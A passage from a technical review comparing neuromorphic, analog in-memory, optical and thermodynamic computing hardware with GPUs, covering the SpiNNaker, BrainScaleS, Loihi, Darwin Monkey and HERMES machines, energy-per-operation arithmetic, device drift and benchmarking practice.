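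The simulation ran 20 times slower than real time. The model needed steps of 0.1 milliseconds for accurate spike times, which gives a 200-megahertz processor only 20,000 clock cycles per step. In one version of the model, some processors received more than 300 packets in a step, so they had fewer than 70 cycles for each packet even if they did nothing else. Activity also came in bursts. Once the network had settled, it averaged about 25 spikes per step but peaked at more than three times that, and the first step produced over 4,000.

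Rhodes and colleagues solved this in software by giving different jobs to different processors, so the ones updating neurons no longer had to handle all the incoming spikes as well. The model then ran in real time, and it sustained that speed for 12 hours in repeated tests. Its firing rates and correlations matched those from a conventional simulator.

The real-time run used 12 boards of 48 chips, or 10,368 processors, according to *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025). That is about seven neurons per processor instead of 1,000. If the whole machine ran similar models at that density, it would hold about 7.7 million neurons, less than 1% of the billion its designers wanted. Each processor could simulate many more neurons in models with longer time steps and fewer synapses, so the billion is better read as a figure for those less demanding models.

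The real-time run also used far more energy than expected, about 600 nanojoules per synaptic event, compared with the 20 and 110 that Rhodes and colleagues cite from earlier SpiNNaker measurements. The 600-nanojoule figure is roughly 20 million times Frank and Edwards's estimate for the brain. Some of that gap comes from SpiNNaker's old 130-nanometre chip process, and much of the rest comes from using general-purpose processors to simulate neurons.

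Each SpiNNaker2 chip has 152 ARM processors. The chip's designers added accelerator circuits for particular kinds of calculation but kept the programmable processors, according to Yousefzadeh (2025), *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays*. SpiNNcloud, the Dresden company that sells the machines, renamed itself Sparxity in October 2026. Its JUBIS system at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany has 656,640 processors, according to Peddie (2026), *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*. At 152 processors per chip, that is 4,320 chips.

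Sparxity says it has built 70,000 chips and deployed 12 racks (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*). Together, the chips would have about 10.6 million processors, slightly more than the 10 million originally planned for a single brain-simulation machine. But Sparxity now sells the hardware mainly for calculations that can skip many zeros, including AI inference.

### BrainScaleS and analog speed

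In an analog neuron, a capacitor stores the voltage, and charge leaks away through a circuit that acts as a resistor. The time constant is the product of the resistance and the capacitance. The voltage settles to its next value physically, as a cell membrane's does, so no processor calculates it.

The designer can choose how fast this happens. A typical neuron has a time constant of about 10 milliseconds. To match it, a capacitor of 1 picofarad, a convenient size for a chip, would need a resistance of 10 billion ohms. With 10 million ohms, the time constant is 10 microseconds and the neuron runs 1,000 times faster. Neurogrid uses extremely small currents to run at biological speed. BrainScaleS uses larger currents and runs faster than biology, by about 10,000 times in its first generation and about 1,000 times in its second.

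At 1,000 times biological speed, a day of simulated activity takes 86 seconds. This speed is useful for studying development or slow learning, which take too long to simulate in real time. But it makes communication harder, because spikes also arrive 1,000 times as often and the analog circuits cannot pause for a late one while their voltages keep leaking. SpiNNaker, by contrast, can slow its timer if packets build up, as it did in 2018.

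The first BrainScaleS machine dealt with this by leaving the silicon wafer whole, as Mead had proposed for large analog systems. Senk and colleagues describe 384 chips on each wafer, connected by a network that sets up fixed paths for spikes instead of routing each packet separately. Each wafer held roughly 200,000 neurons. Fixed paths are fast but make the wiring less flexible, and a network with many long-range connections can run out of them.

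Analog devices vary, so a network trained on one chip does not transfer cleanly to another. Users have to calibrate each chip or train the network on the hardware itself.

BrainScaleS-2 returned to single chips. Each has 512 neurons and up to 212,000 synapses, according to Science News' *More brainlike computers could change AI for the better*. One chip runs fast enough to produce as much simulated activity per second as half a million neurons running in real time, but its network still has only 512 neurons. Mihai Petrovici, a researcher at the University of Bern, trained BrainScaleS-2 to play the video game *Pong*, using a thousandth of the energy of a CPU simulating the same network. As of 2025, the teams working on the system had no plans to scale it up.

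### Digital chips with built-in neurons

IBM's TrueNorth, Intel's Loihi 2 and Zhejiang University's Darwin3 are a compromise between these two designs. They are digital, so they avoid the variability of analog circuits, but their processing circuits are built specifically for neurons.

TrueNorth has 4,096 cores, each with 256 neurons and a grid of 256 by 256 synapses. It uses 70 milliwatts in real-time operation. Its power density, about 20 milliwatts per square centimetre, is several thousand times lower than an H100's. The trade-off is very limited wiring. Yousefzadeh notes that each neuron can send spikes to only one core, so it reaches at most 256 synapses directly. The US defence research agency DARPA gave IBM about $42 million for this work between 2008 and 2011, and IBM later assembled a system with 64 million neurons for running deep neural networks. In 2023 IBM introduced a successor,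 NorthPole.

Hala Point contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case about the size of a microwave oven. Every core reads its own small memory, which gives the machine a total memory bandwidth that Intel rates at 16 petabytes a second, nearly 5,000 times that of an H100. The cores can exchange 3.5 petabytes a second, but the links between chips carry only 5 terabytes a second, which is 700 times less. A network that spans many chips therefore has to keep most of its spikes within individual chips.

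Intel also rates Hala Point at more than 380 trillion 8-bit synaptic operations a second, or about 3,000 for each of its 128 billion synapses. AI Impacts estimates that a synapse in the brain carries 0.1 to 2 signals a second. The arithmetic is much faster than matching that rate requires, so memory limits the machine's size.

Hala Point is at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. As of May 2025, Intel presented Loihi 2 as its current neuromorphic chip. A syndicated article in the Mammoth Times (2026) reported a Loihi 3 with 8 million neurons and 64 billion synapses, but Intel has not confirmed it and the numbers look wrong. The article describes an eightfold increase in capacity, but 64 billion synapses would be more than 500 times the number per chip in Hala Point.

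Darwin Monkey, also called Wukong, has 960 Darwin3 chips in 15 servers. *Darwin3* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes the chip as a grid of 24 by 24 nodes. One node manages the chip and the other 575 contain neurons, about 4,100 each. Users can program both the neuron model and the learning rule. To save memory, the chip compresses repeated patterns of connections instead of listing every synapse.

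The same group has measured a version with 64 of these chips on a single wafer-sized base. This wafer has 150 million neurons and 6.4 billion synapses and uses 100 watts, according to *DarwinWafer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Its hottest chip reached only 36°C. They also report 4.9 picojoules per synaptic operation and a peak of 64 trillion operations a second, but at that energy per operation, the peak rate would take over 300 watts. At 100 watts, the wafer probably did about 20 trillion operations a second. Either way, a synaptic operation takes well over ten times as much energy as an 8-bit operation on a Rubin GPU, although they are not equivalent.

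### Reaching 100 trillion synapses

Darwin Monkey uses about 2,000 watts for just over 100 billion synapses, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil 'Brain-Like' Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). That is 20 nanowatts per synapse. If power grows in proportion to the number of synapses, a machine with the brain's 10¹⁴ would need

$$\frac{2{,}000}{10^{11}} \times 10^{14} = 2 \times 10^{6} \text{ watts}$$

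or 2 megawatts, 100,000 times the brain's 20 watts. It would consist of a thousand Darwin Monkeys with nearly a million chips. The same calculation gives very different results for other machines:

| Machine | Power per synapse | Power for 10¹⁴ synapses |
|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth, one chip | 0.27 nW | 27 kW |
| Neurogrid | Up to 0.4 nW | 40 kW |
| DarwinWafer | 16 nW | 1.6 MW |
| Darwin Monkey | 20 nW | 2 MW |
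| Hala Point, at maximum power | 20 nW | 2 MW |
| SpiNNaker, running the cortex model | 1,900 nW | 190 MW |
| Human brain | 0.0002 nW | 20 W |

The two lowest power figures for machines, Neurogrid's and TrueNorth's, are for very restricted synapses. Neurogrid's synapses cannot be adjusted individually. TrueNorth's figure also covers only the chips, excluding the boards and links needed to connect 390,000 of them. A machine that runs faster than biology uses more power per synapse, but each synapse also does more work.

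The main assumption is that power grows in proportion to size, which is reasonable if most connections stay within a chip. If power instead grew with the square of size, as Boahen calculated for flat layouts with private long wires, a thousandfold increase in size would take Darwin Monkey from 2 kilowatts to 2 gigawatts. On the other hand, Darwin3 uses a 22-nanometre process, which is several generations old, and a newer one would lower the starting power.

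A data centre could easily supply 2 megawatts, but 350 Rubin GPUs could hold the same number of one-byte synapses in memory and would use about 630 kilowatts. That figure excludes networking and cooling, and GPUs might be slow at simulating sparse spikes. Still, present neuromorphic machines have no obvious power advantage over conventional hardware with enough memory to store a brain's worth of synapses.

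A conventional supercomputer has already simulated a network of this size. In 2012 a team from IBM and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used Sequoia to simulate 2.08 billion TrueNorth-type cores, with 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses. The simulation used all 96 of Sequoia's racks, which held 1.57 million processor cores and 1.5 petabytes of memory, about 11 bytes of memory per synapse. It ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so one second of activity took about 26 minutes.

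Sequoia was therefore simulating as much activity per second as a real-time machine with 89 billion synapses, slightly fewer than Darwin Monkey has. It used around 4,000 times as much power as Darwin Monkey, partly because chips have improved over a decade and partly because of the inefficiency of imitating specialised circuits on general-purpose processors. But Sequoia had enough memory to hold the whole network, and no neuromorphic machine has had even a thousandth as many synapses.

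### What the machines did once running

Sequoia's simulation had more neurons and synapses than the human brain but showed no intelligence. It tested whether software could run IBM's chip design at that scale, and the network had not learned to do anything. When IBM compared an earlier simulation, with a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, to a cat's brain, other neuroscientists objected.

Neuron counts are also a poor measure of how closely a machine resembles a brain. Hala Point has about as many neurons as an owl, and Zhejiang University's *World's first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025) describes Darwin Monkey's count as close to a macaque's. But Darwin Monkey has only about 50 synapses per neuron, compared with more than 1,000 in the human brain. It has over 2% of the human brain's neurons but about 0.1% of its synapses. The synapse percentage is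 more informative because a network stores most of what it has learned in its synapses.

Even a count of synapses or weights is a poor guide to ability unless the network has been trained well. Science News describes an experiment at MIT in which several networks learned to fly a drone towards objects in a wood. A network with 34 neurons and about 12,000 weights found a red chair in unfamiliar surroundings more reliably than a standard network with about 250,000 weights. The designers had based the smaller network's equations on a worm's nervous system. Its advantage came from those equations and the training, and it used no special hardware.

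Running a language model on Darwin Monkey is probably the most impressive task done on any of these machines. Zhejiang University says that the computer runs a "brain-inspired" version of DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, for logical reasoning, writing and mathematics. The university gives no test scores, speed or model size. DeepSeek's large models have 671 billion weights, several times the number of synapses in the machine, so this is presumably a much smaller version. Running it is good evidence that Darwin Monkey can do useful AI work, but not that it has a new ability, because GPUs run such models routinely.

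The university also says that Darwin Monkey can simulate the brains of roundworms, zebrafish, mice and macaques, though Liu and Lu (2025) write in *神经拟态类脑计算机"悟空"问世*, a Guangming Daily report, that it can do so "preliminarily". Zhu and colleagues published details of zebrafish and mouse models that ran on the 64-chip wafer. The zebrafish model had 70,000 neurons and 640,000 synapses, and two copies fitted on one chip. The mouse model had 9.5 million neurons and 500 million synapses, while a real mouse has about 70 million neurons. It took 32 chips, which had room for 75 million neurons.

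Zhu and colleagues judged these simulations by comparing their pattern of connections with the animal's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in ranking, the zebrafish simulation scored 0.896 and the mouse simulation 0.645. This checks whether the wiring is roughly right. A simulated mouse could score well and still not respond to anything as a mouse would, and they report no tests of behaviour.

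Researchers who build these machines can reply that intelligence was often not the aim. Rhodes told Scallan that the field uses neuromorphic systems both for AI tasks and for modelling the nervous system. Neither SpiNNaker nor BrainScaleS should count as a failed attempt at AI. SpiNNaker's 12-hour runs are a success as modelling because they let neuroscientists watch slow changes in a realistic circuit, and BrainScaleS came out of the Human Brain Project, a European effort to model the brain in computers.

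The cortex model that SpiNNaker ran reproduces basic features of cortical activity, such as irregular firing at realistic rates, but it does not learn or process information for any purpose. Senk and colleagues report that its correlation measures stay the same when every synapse in a group has the same average weight. The test therefore shows that hardware can deliver spikes accurately and on time, but it provides almost no evidence about whether individual synapses could store anything useful.

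DARPA funded TrueNorth as part of a programme to build artificial brains for robots, whose intelligence was supposed to grow with the number of neurons and synapses. Zhejiang University calls Darwin Monkey a "stepping stone" towards artificial general intelligence. Larger neuron counts have not yet supported these claims about ability. Patel and Singh conclude that neuromorphic computing is promising but "not yet production-ready at frontier scale".

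## Laboratory tests of analog and in-memory chips

Darwin Monkey and Hala Point keep their weights in small memories beside digital circuits. Analog in-memory chips multiply inside the memory itself, using device physics as Mead proposed. Laboratory chips of this kind have run networks of up to 45 million weights with accuracy close to a digital computer's. The memory arrays use very little energy, but the surrounding circuits use far more, which cancels most of the expected advantage over a GPU running at its peak rate.

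### How a crossbar multiplies

Engineers call an analog chip's grid of wires, with a weight stored as a conductance at each crossing, a crossbar. A two-by-two crossbar might have these conductances, in microamps per volt:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 30 \\ 20 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

To multiply this matrix by the inputs 2 and 1, the chip applies 0.2 volts to the first horizontal wire and 0.1 volts to the second. Ohm's law gives the current through each device, and the currents add up where they meet in the vertical wires:

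$$I_1 = 0.2 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 20 = 4 \qquad I_2 = 0.2 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 5 = 6.5$$

Both results are in microamps. A converter at the end of each vertical wire then turns the current into a digital number. All four multiplications happen at once, and a 256-by-256 array would do 65,536 in one step.

If each conductance is wrong by 5% and both in the first column are too high, the current is 4.2 microamps instead of 4. If one is too high and the other too low, the errors cancel.

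Negative weights make errors more serious. A conductance cannot be negative, so chips usually represent a weight with at least two devices and subtract one current from the other. If the second column above holds the positive halves and the first holds the negative halves, the correct output is 6.5 − 4 = 2.5. If the positive halves' conductances are 5% too high and the negative halves' are 5% too low, the output is 6.825 − 3.8 = 3.025, which is 21% too high.

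Larger arrays average out some of this error. With 256 similar inputs and only positive weights, independent errors of 5% in each product would change the total by about 0.3%. But in a real network the positive and negative products largely cancel, so the total is small and the typical error stays near 5% of it.

A language model can tolerate a little noise of this kind. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, a 2024 paper, reports simulated results for Llama 3.1 8B after training to make the model more robust. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, fell from 78.9% without noise to 73.4% at a noise level of 5% and 67.7% at 6.7%.

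### Variation, drift and precision

These experiments commonly use phase-change, resistive or flash memory. A phase-change device contains a material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when disordered, and heat pulses switch it between the two states. In a resistive device, a voltage forms a conducting path through an insulating oxide. Flash memory traps charge on an insulated part of a transistor.

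The same programming pulse does not always produce the same conductance. In Quanta Magazine's *New Chip Expands the Possibilities for AI*, H.-S. Philip Wong, an engineer at Stanford, compares the path through a resistive device to lightning, which takes a different route each time. Engineers therefore write a weight, read it back and correct it. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes IBM's HERMES chip, which repeats this cycle up to 30 times and uses four devices for each weight, two for each sign. Engineers can also add random errors to the weights during training so that the network learns to work despite them.

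Phase-change devices also lose conductance over time, according to

$$G(t) = G(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

where *G*(*t*<sub>0</sub>) is the conductance at an initial time *t*<sub>0</sub> and the exponent *ν* sets the rate of drift. If *ν* is 0.05, for example, a device loses 11% of its conductance between one second and ten seconds after programming, and another 11% of what remains between ten seconds and a hundred. After a day it has lost 43%.

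A chip can correct the average loss by scaling up all its outputs, but devices drift at different rates. After a day, a correction based on a drift exponent of 0.05 would leave a device with an exponent of 0.04 about 12% too high and one with an exponent of 0.06 about 11% too low. Reprogramming the array removes these errors until the devices drift again.

Errors from programming, reading and drift limit the precision of a weight. Le Gallo and colleagues found that HERMES was about as accurate as a digital chip with weights of 3 to 4 bits. This precision is often enough for inference, but the network usually has to be prepared for it.

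### The cost of conversion

*SimSkip* (2026) uses a model in which one 8-bit conversion from analog to digital takes 1.929 picojoules. In a 256-by-256 array, each conversion covers 256 multiply-adds, or 512 operations, so it adds

$$\frac{1.929 \text{ pJ}}{512} \approx 3.8 \text{ femtojoules}$$

to each operation. That is far below the 103 femtojoules of an 8-bit operation on Rubin at its rated peak, but 38 times the 0.1 femtojoules that Marinella allowed for the resistors alone.

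Some designs convert several times for each output. If a chip applies an 8-bit input one bit at a time and converts after every bit, it needs eight conversions, and the conversion energy rises to 30 femtojoules per operation. Also splitting each 8-bit weight among four 2-bit devices in separate columns raises it to 121 femtojoules, more than the whole operation takes on Rubin.

Designers can avoid the repeated conversions by letting each multiplication take longer. HERMES represents an input by the length of a voltage pulse and converts the total current once. Another method stores charge on a capacitor until all the input bits have arrived.

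Precision is harder to buy. The exact sum of 256 products of 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights can need 20 bits. *Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures* (2023) estimates the energy of a *b*-bit conversion at voltage *V* as

$$E = (k_1 b + k_2 4^b)V^2$$

with *k*<sub>1</sub> = 100 femtojoules and *k*<sub>2</sub> = 0.001 femtojoules, for a voltage in volts. At 1 volt, an 8-bit conversion takes 0.87 picojoules, a 12-bit one 18, and a 20-bit one 1.1 million. Even when 512 operations share it, the 20-bit conversion would use about 20,000 times as much energy per operation as Rubin. Analog chips therefore have to round their sums.

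*Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) argues that removing even one bit can save a lot of energy, because conversion energy quadruples with each added bit once noise sets the limit. But by the formula above, the noise limit matters only from about 10 bits up, and going from 8 bits to 7 would save 17%.

A taller array shares each conversion among more operations, but typical sums use less of the converter's range. The largest possible sum grows in proportion to the number of rows *h*, while a typical sum grows only with √*h*. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) notes that the useful signal fills only about 1/√*h* of the full range. With 256 rows, that is one sixteenth, which wastes 4 of an 8-bit converter's bits. Designers can recover those bits by narrowing the range, but the converter then cuts off unusually large sums.

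In ISAAC, an influential accelerator design, the supporting circuits use about half the energy of each array unit and a third of its area, according to *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026). Converters account for the largest share.

### How often a chip can rewrite its weights

Training puts much greater demands on the memory than inference does, because every step changes the weights. Training Llama 3 70B on its 15 trillion tokens in batches of 10 million would take 1.5 million updates.

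Flash typically wears out after 1,000 to 100,000 rewrites, so it would fail well before completing the 1.5 million updates needed. The endurance of resistive memory varies widely. The device in *A Memristor Array That Holds 32 Stable States for Brain-Like Computing* (2026) survived 100,000 switching cycles, a fifteenth of the number needed. Phase-change memory typically lasts for 100 million cycles or more, which would be enough even if each update took 30 pulses, a total of 45 million pulses.

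These comparisons are rough, since a small adjustment may cause less wear than a full switch. A training update also usually changes a weight by much less than one step of a 4-bit scale, so an analog device cannot record it reliably. A digital memory can hold an accurate copy of the weights, but the chip then has to move data to and from that memory.

Inference avoids most of this wear because it rarely changes the weights. A device that lasts for 100,000 rewrites could take new weights every day for more than 270 years. Analog chips are therefore much better suited to running a finished model than to training one.

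### From NeuRRAM to stacked flash

NeuRRAM was an important early test because its accuracy results came entirely from hardware. In *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory*, Wan, Kubendran and colleagues (2022) warn that simulations often overestimate accuracy because they omit some of a real chip's faults. NeuRRAM has 48 cores, each with 256 by 256 resistive devices, and uses two devices per weight, so it holds about 1.6 million weights. It lets each output wire settle to a voltage instead of measuring currents, which avoids the large transistors that heavy currents require.

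NeuRRAM correctly classified 99.0% of handwritten digits and 85.7% of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Wan and colleagues found these accuracies comparable to those of software with 4-bit weights. The product of the chip's energy use and computing time was 1.6 to 2.3 times lower than for earlier resistive chips, not counting data movement between layers. Quanta Magazine reports the team's claim of up to 1,000 times better energy efficiency than digital computers, but doesn't specify the processor, task or batch size used for the comparison.

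HERMES is a 144-square-millimetre chip with 64 cores and 4.2 million weights. It scored 92.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.7% for the same network in software. Its photo captions matched the software's in quality, although a conventional program first extracted each photo's features. Outputs had to travel off the chip between layers.

The HERMES chip's best-known efficiency figure, 9.76 trillion operations per joule, comes from a fast mode that Le Gallo and colleagues did not use for their accuracy tests. They used a slower mode that handles each combination of positive and negative inputs and weights separately. In this mode the chip performs 2.48 trillion operations per joule, or 0.40 picojoules per operation. The H100 uses slightly less, 0.35 picojoules, at its dense 8-bit peak, but HERMES is made with an older 14-nanometre process.

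Even 0.40 picojoules covers only the arrays, the input circuits and the converters. Le Gallo and colleagues also measured a complete layer of the photograph-sorting network, with 2,016 by 224 weights. It used 1.51 microjoules for one input, or

$$\frac{1.51 \times 10^{-6}}{2 \times 2{,}016 \times 224} \approx 1.7 \text{ picojoules}$$

per operation. The main part of the captioning network used about 1.3. Digital processing and communication therefore raised the energy three- or fourfold.

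HERMES would still compare well with a GPU that had to read every weight from main memory at batch size one. The reading alone would take about 12 picojoules per operation, by Ma and Patterson's figures for the newest memory. But the 4 million weights HERMES holds would fit easily in a GPU's on-chip memory, where reading takes much less energy. An analog chip has to hold a much larger model to get the full benefit of keeping weights in place. Llama 3 8B would need about 1,900 HERMES chips.

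*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip from IBM and the memory maker Micron that joins IBM's computing circuits to a stack of flash memory. It can hold 25 million weights in 5 square millimetres, more than 150 times the density of HERMES. At that density, 8 billion weights would fit into about 1,600 square millimetres, twice the area of an H100.

The higher density reduces parallelism, because the 48 layers of weights share one set of converters and only one layer of each array can compute at a time. A multiplication takes 360 nanoseconds, so working through every layer takes at least 17 microseconds. The supporting circuits occupy 20 times as much area as the flash devices.

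Narayanan and colleagues ran an image network with 11 million weights, using the chip for the matrix multiplications and software for everything else. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 96.0% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, it fell from 79.8% to 76.6%, so the same kind of error can reduce accuracy considerably more on a harder task.

*An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) describes IBM's earlier speech chip. Several of these chips together ran the 45-million-weight network mentioned above, using more than 140 million phase-change devices. The chips had no digital processing cores, so some of the computation ran off-chip.

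| Chip | Memory | Weights per chip | Accuracy gap to the digital baseline | Energy per operation, arrays and converters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRRAM | Resistive | 1.6 million | Comparable to 4-bit software | — |
| HERMES, accurate mode | Phase-change | 4.2 million | 0.9 points, CIFAR-10 | 0.40 pJ |
| IBM speech chip | Phase-change | 8.9 million | 0.9 points, speech transcription | 0.05 pJ |
| IBM and Micron flash chip | Flash | 25 million | 0.4 points, CIFAR-10; 3.2 points, CIFAR-100 | 0.24 pJ |

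In-memory computing can also be digital, which avoids analog errors and converters. Narayanan and colleagues list a 2026 design that puts digital arithmetic inside SRAM and uses 0.016 picojoules per 8-bit operation. But it holds only 131,072 weights, and the energy figure excludes loading new ones. Analog memory's main advantage over such a design is density.

### Language models on analog hardware

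The largest language-model test on a real analog chip in these experiments used ALBERT, a small model that analyses text but does not write it. In *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, Chen, Ambrogio and colleagues (2025) stored its 7.1 million weights in 28.3 million phase-change devices. The model fit on one chip because its 12 layers share the same weights. Its average score on seven language tasks was 1.8% below the digital version's. Drift lowered accuracy by about 5% over 30 days, but recalibration reduced the loss to less than 1%.

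Tests of larger models rely on simulation. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, retrained Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B to cope with noise and coarse conversion between analog and digital signals. The models then performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit signals. The drawback is that the retraining took billions of tokens.

Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, found a way to avoid retraining. One unusually large value forces an analog-to-digital converter to cover a wide range, which leaves fewer steps for the ordinary values. Their method mixes the values before conversion and reverses the mixing digitally afterwards. For example, mixing four outputs of 8, 0, 0 and 0 can give four values of size 4, so the converter needs only half the range. The same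 mixing spreads out large weights, and it adds less than 1% to the number of operations.

One simulation tested Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, on resistive memory with 6-bit converters, one day after programming. The model's average score on four tests was 74.4% on a digital computer and 27.0% on the unmodified analog hardware. A new method that avoids retraining the full model raised the analog score to 72.2%. Smaller models recovered less, which is encouraging for large-scale use. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) also avoids full retraining, by training only a small number of parameters.

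These are good results, but Wan's warning about simulations applies to them. Phi-4 is about 2,000 times larger than the ALBERT model that ran on a chip. Analog arrays also cannot do all of a language model's computation. Attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, multiplies values that the model has just computed, so Karfakis and Gupta assign it to digital circuits.

### The Peking University chip

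In July 2026, *Science* published a paper on a phase-change chip that uses drift as part of the calculation. Yang Yuchao of Peking University led the work, which the university announced under the headline *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026). The headline is misleading, because the chip reconstructs the shape of the brain's surface and does not imitate a brain.

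The method combines a neural network with a differential equation and follows the result in small steps. The calculation becomes unstable if the steps are too large and slow if they are too small, so a conventional program repeatedly tests and adjusts their size. The chip instead represents the step size by a device's conductance and uses predictable drift to carry out the search, as Diao (2026) explains in *较GPU提速高达478.18倍，首款毫秒级神经动力学芯片问世*, a China Science Daily report. Other devices store the network's weights and multiply in the usual way.

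The abstract of *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) reports that one iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds at an error tolerance of 10⁻⁷. The design was 3.8 to 36 times faster than the best specialised chips for the task and used 12 to 25 times less power. Chik (2026) reports in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* that a full reconstruction takes less than half a second.

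Peking University reports a speed-up of 50 to 478 times over NVIDIA's A100 GPU on reconstructing the brain's surface, but it gives no batch size, and the result combines hardware measurements with simulations. The A100 dates from 2020 and is three generations older than Rubin. The task also suits GPUs poorly because each step depends on the one before, so a GPU cannot run the steps in parallel.

The chip's computing arrays cover only 0.28 square millimetres, roughly a three-thousandth of the area of an A100. At the density of HERMES's arrays, they would hold about 35,000 weights. The experiment is good evidence that analog physics can speed up a well-chosen calculation, but it provides almost no evidence about running a large language model.

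### Optical and thermodynamic processors

An optical processor carries its inputs as light. Modulators scale the brightness of each beam by a weight, and a detector adds up the light that reaches it. Several colours can pass through the same circuit at once, and light loses little energy over short distances.

In 2025, the American company Lightmatter reported one of the strongest measured results. Its processor did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts. That is 1.2 picojoules per operation, more than the 0.71 an H100 uses at its 16-bit peak. Williams, Jin and Papp, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used pulses of light in a resonator to carry out a language model's attention step.

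Optical chips also need converters, and optical components are large. A component measuring 10 micrometres on each side takes up as much area as 500 weights in the IBM and Micron flash chip. Most of the weights in a model with billions of them would therefore have to be kept in separate memory, which brings back the data traffic that in-memory computing is supposed to remove.

Thermodynamic chips use electrical noise to compute. Their circuits fluctuate at random, and engineers adjust the connections so that low-energy states occur more often than high-energy ones. Repeated readings give random samples from a chosen probability distribution, and some AI methods need many such samples. Normal Computing, an American company, has built a board with eight connected circuits that draws these samples and inverts 8-by-8 matrices.

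The main obstacle is size, because connecting every pair among eight circuits takes 28 links, while connecting every pair among a thousand would take almost 500,000. Designers can leave out most of the links, but the chip can then represent fewer distributions directly. Most language models also run mainly on matrix multiplication and use random sampling only at the end of each token, so they would have to be redesigned to benefit much from this hardware.

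## Head-to-head measurements against GPUs

Many of the efficiency figures for neuromorphic and in-memory chips come from tests that did not include a GPU. Studies that tested both kinds of hardware had fairly consistent results. Neuromorphic chips can be thousands of times more efficient on very small networks that receive one input at a time, but GPUs are more efficient once they can process many inputs together. The largest language model in the neuromorphic tests has 370 million weights, far fewer than a frontier model.

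### What a fair comparison holds equal

Both machines should do the same task to the same accuracy, because a less accurate network usually needs less computation. They should also use similar numerical precision, or the comparison mixes the effect of the number format with that of the hardware.

The chips should come from similar manufacturing generations, or the comparison should at least allow for the difference. Batch size needs to match the intended use, which is often one input at a time for a robot and many for a data centre.

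Power figures can cover a chip, a card or a whole machine. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) report in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* that sixteen cards carrying IBM's NorthPole chip use 672 watts, or 42 watts each. A full rack of 288 cards uses 30 kilowatts, or 104 watts per card, because the host servers also need power. Measuring one system at the card and the other at the wall socket could therefore create a spurious 2.5-fold difference in power.

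Software matters as much as any of these. Senk and colleagues argue that a neuromorphic machine is worth building only if it beats mass-produced processors running the best possible software. This standard is hard to meet because researchers tend to spend more time tuning their own chip than the processors they compare it with.

Headline claims often fail several of these tests. Intel says that Loihi-based systems use 100 times less energy than conventional CPUs and GPUs and run up to 50 times faster. These figures combine CPUs with GPUs and AI inference with optimisation, so they don't show the advantage over a GPU on either task. Peking University's claim of a 478-fold speed-up over an A100 has no stated batch size and is partly based on simulation.

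Through the NeuroBench project, universities and companies are trying to agree on common benchmarking rules. *The neurobench framework for benchmarking neuromorphic computing algorithms and systems* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2025) divides the benchmarks into two tracks. The algorithm track, which can be run on any computer, measures a network's accuracy, memory needs, share of zeros and number of operations. The system track measures the speed and energy use of complete hardware on set tasks.

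Separating the tracks keeps a good algorithm from being mistaken for a good chip. But converting an operation count into energy requires knowing how far the data travel. NeuroBench's first tasks were also small, such as learning new spoken keywords and detecting objects in the output of event cameras, which report only changes in brightness. These tasks test the uses that neuromorphic engineers intend, and would provide little information about running a large language model.

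*Benchmarking Neuromorphic Hardware and Its Energy Expenditure* describes SNABSuite, an earlier open-source suite with tests at three levels: basic hardware limits, small building blocks that many networks share, and full applications. One benchmark isn't enough to compare hardware, because tests of basic limits are relevant to every program but don't measure useful work, while full applications measure useful work but give results with limited relevance to other applications.

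### The cortical model since 2018

The longest-running comparison uses the model of 1 square millimetre of cortex that SpiNNaker eventually ran in real time. Before SpiNNaker reached that speed, Knight and Nowotny (2018), in *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions*, ran the model on a single NVIDIA V100. They used their program GeNN, which generates GPU code from a description of a spiking network, and checked its results against those of a conventional simulator.

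The V100 was 11 times faster than SpiNNaker and used about a ninth of the energy. It was also slightly faster than a cluster of 12 dual-processor computers and used about a twentieth of the energy. Senk and colleagues collected these and later results. They include communication equipment in the energy figures, exclude the time spent building the network, and assume that each simulation is accurate enough.

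| System | Year | Chip process | Speed relative to biology | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU cluster, 12 nodes | 2018 | 22 nm | 2.5 times slower | 9.9 µJ |
| SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 2018 | 130 nm | 20 times slower | 4.4 µJ |
| V100 GPU | 2018 | 12 nm | 1.8 times slower | 0.47 µJ |
| SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 2019 | 130 nm | Real time | 0.60 µJ |
| One server with two AMD CPUs | 2022 | 7 nm | 1.5 times faster | 0.33 µJ |
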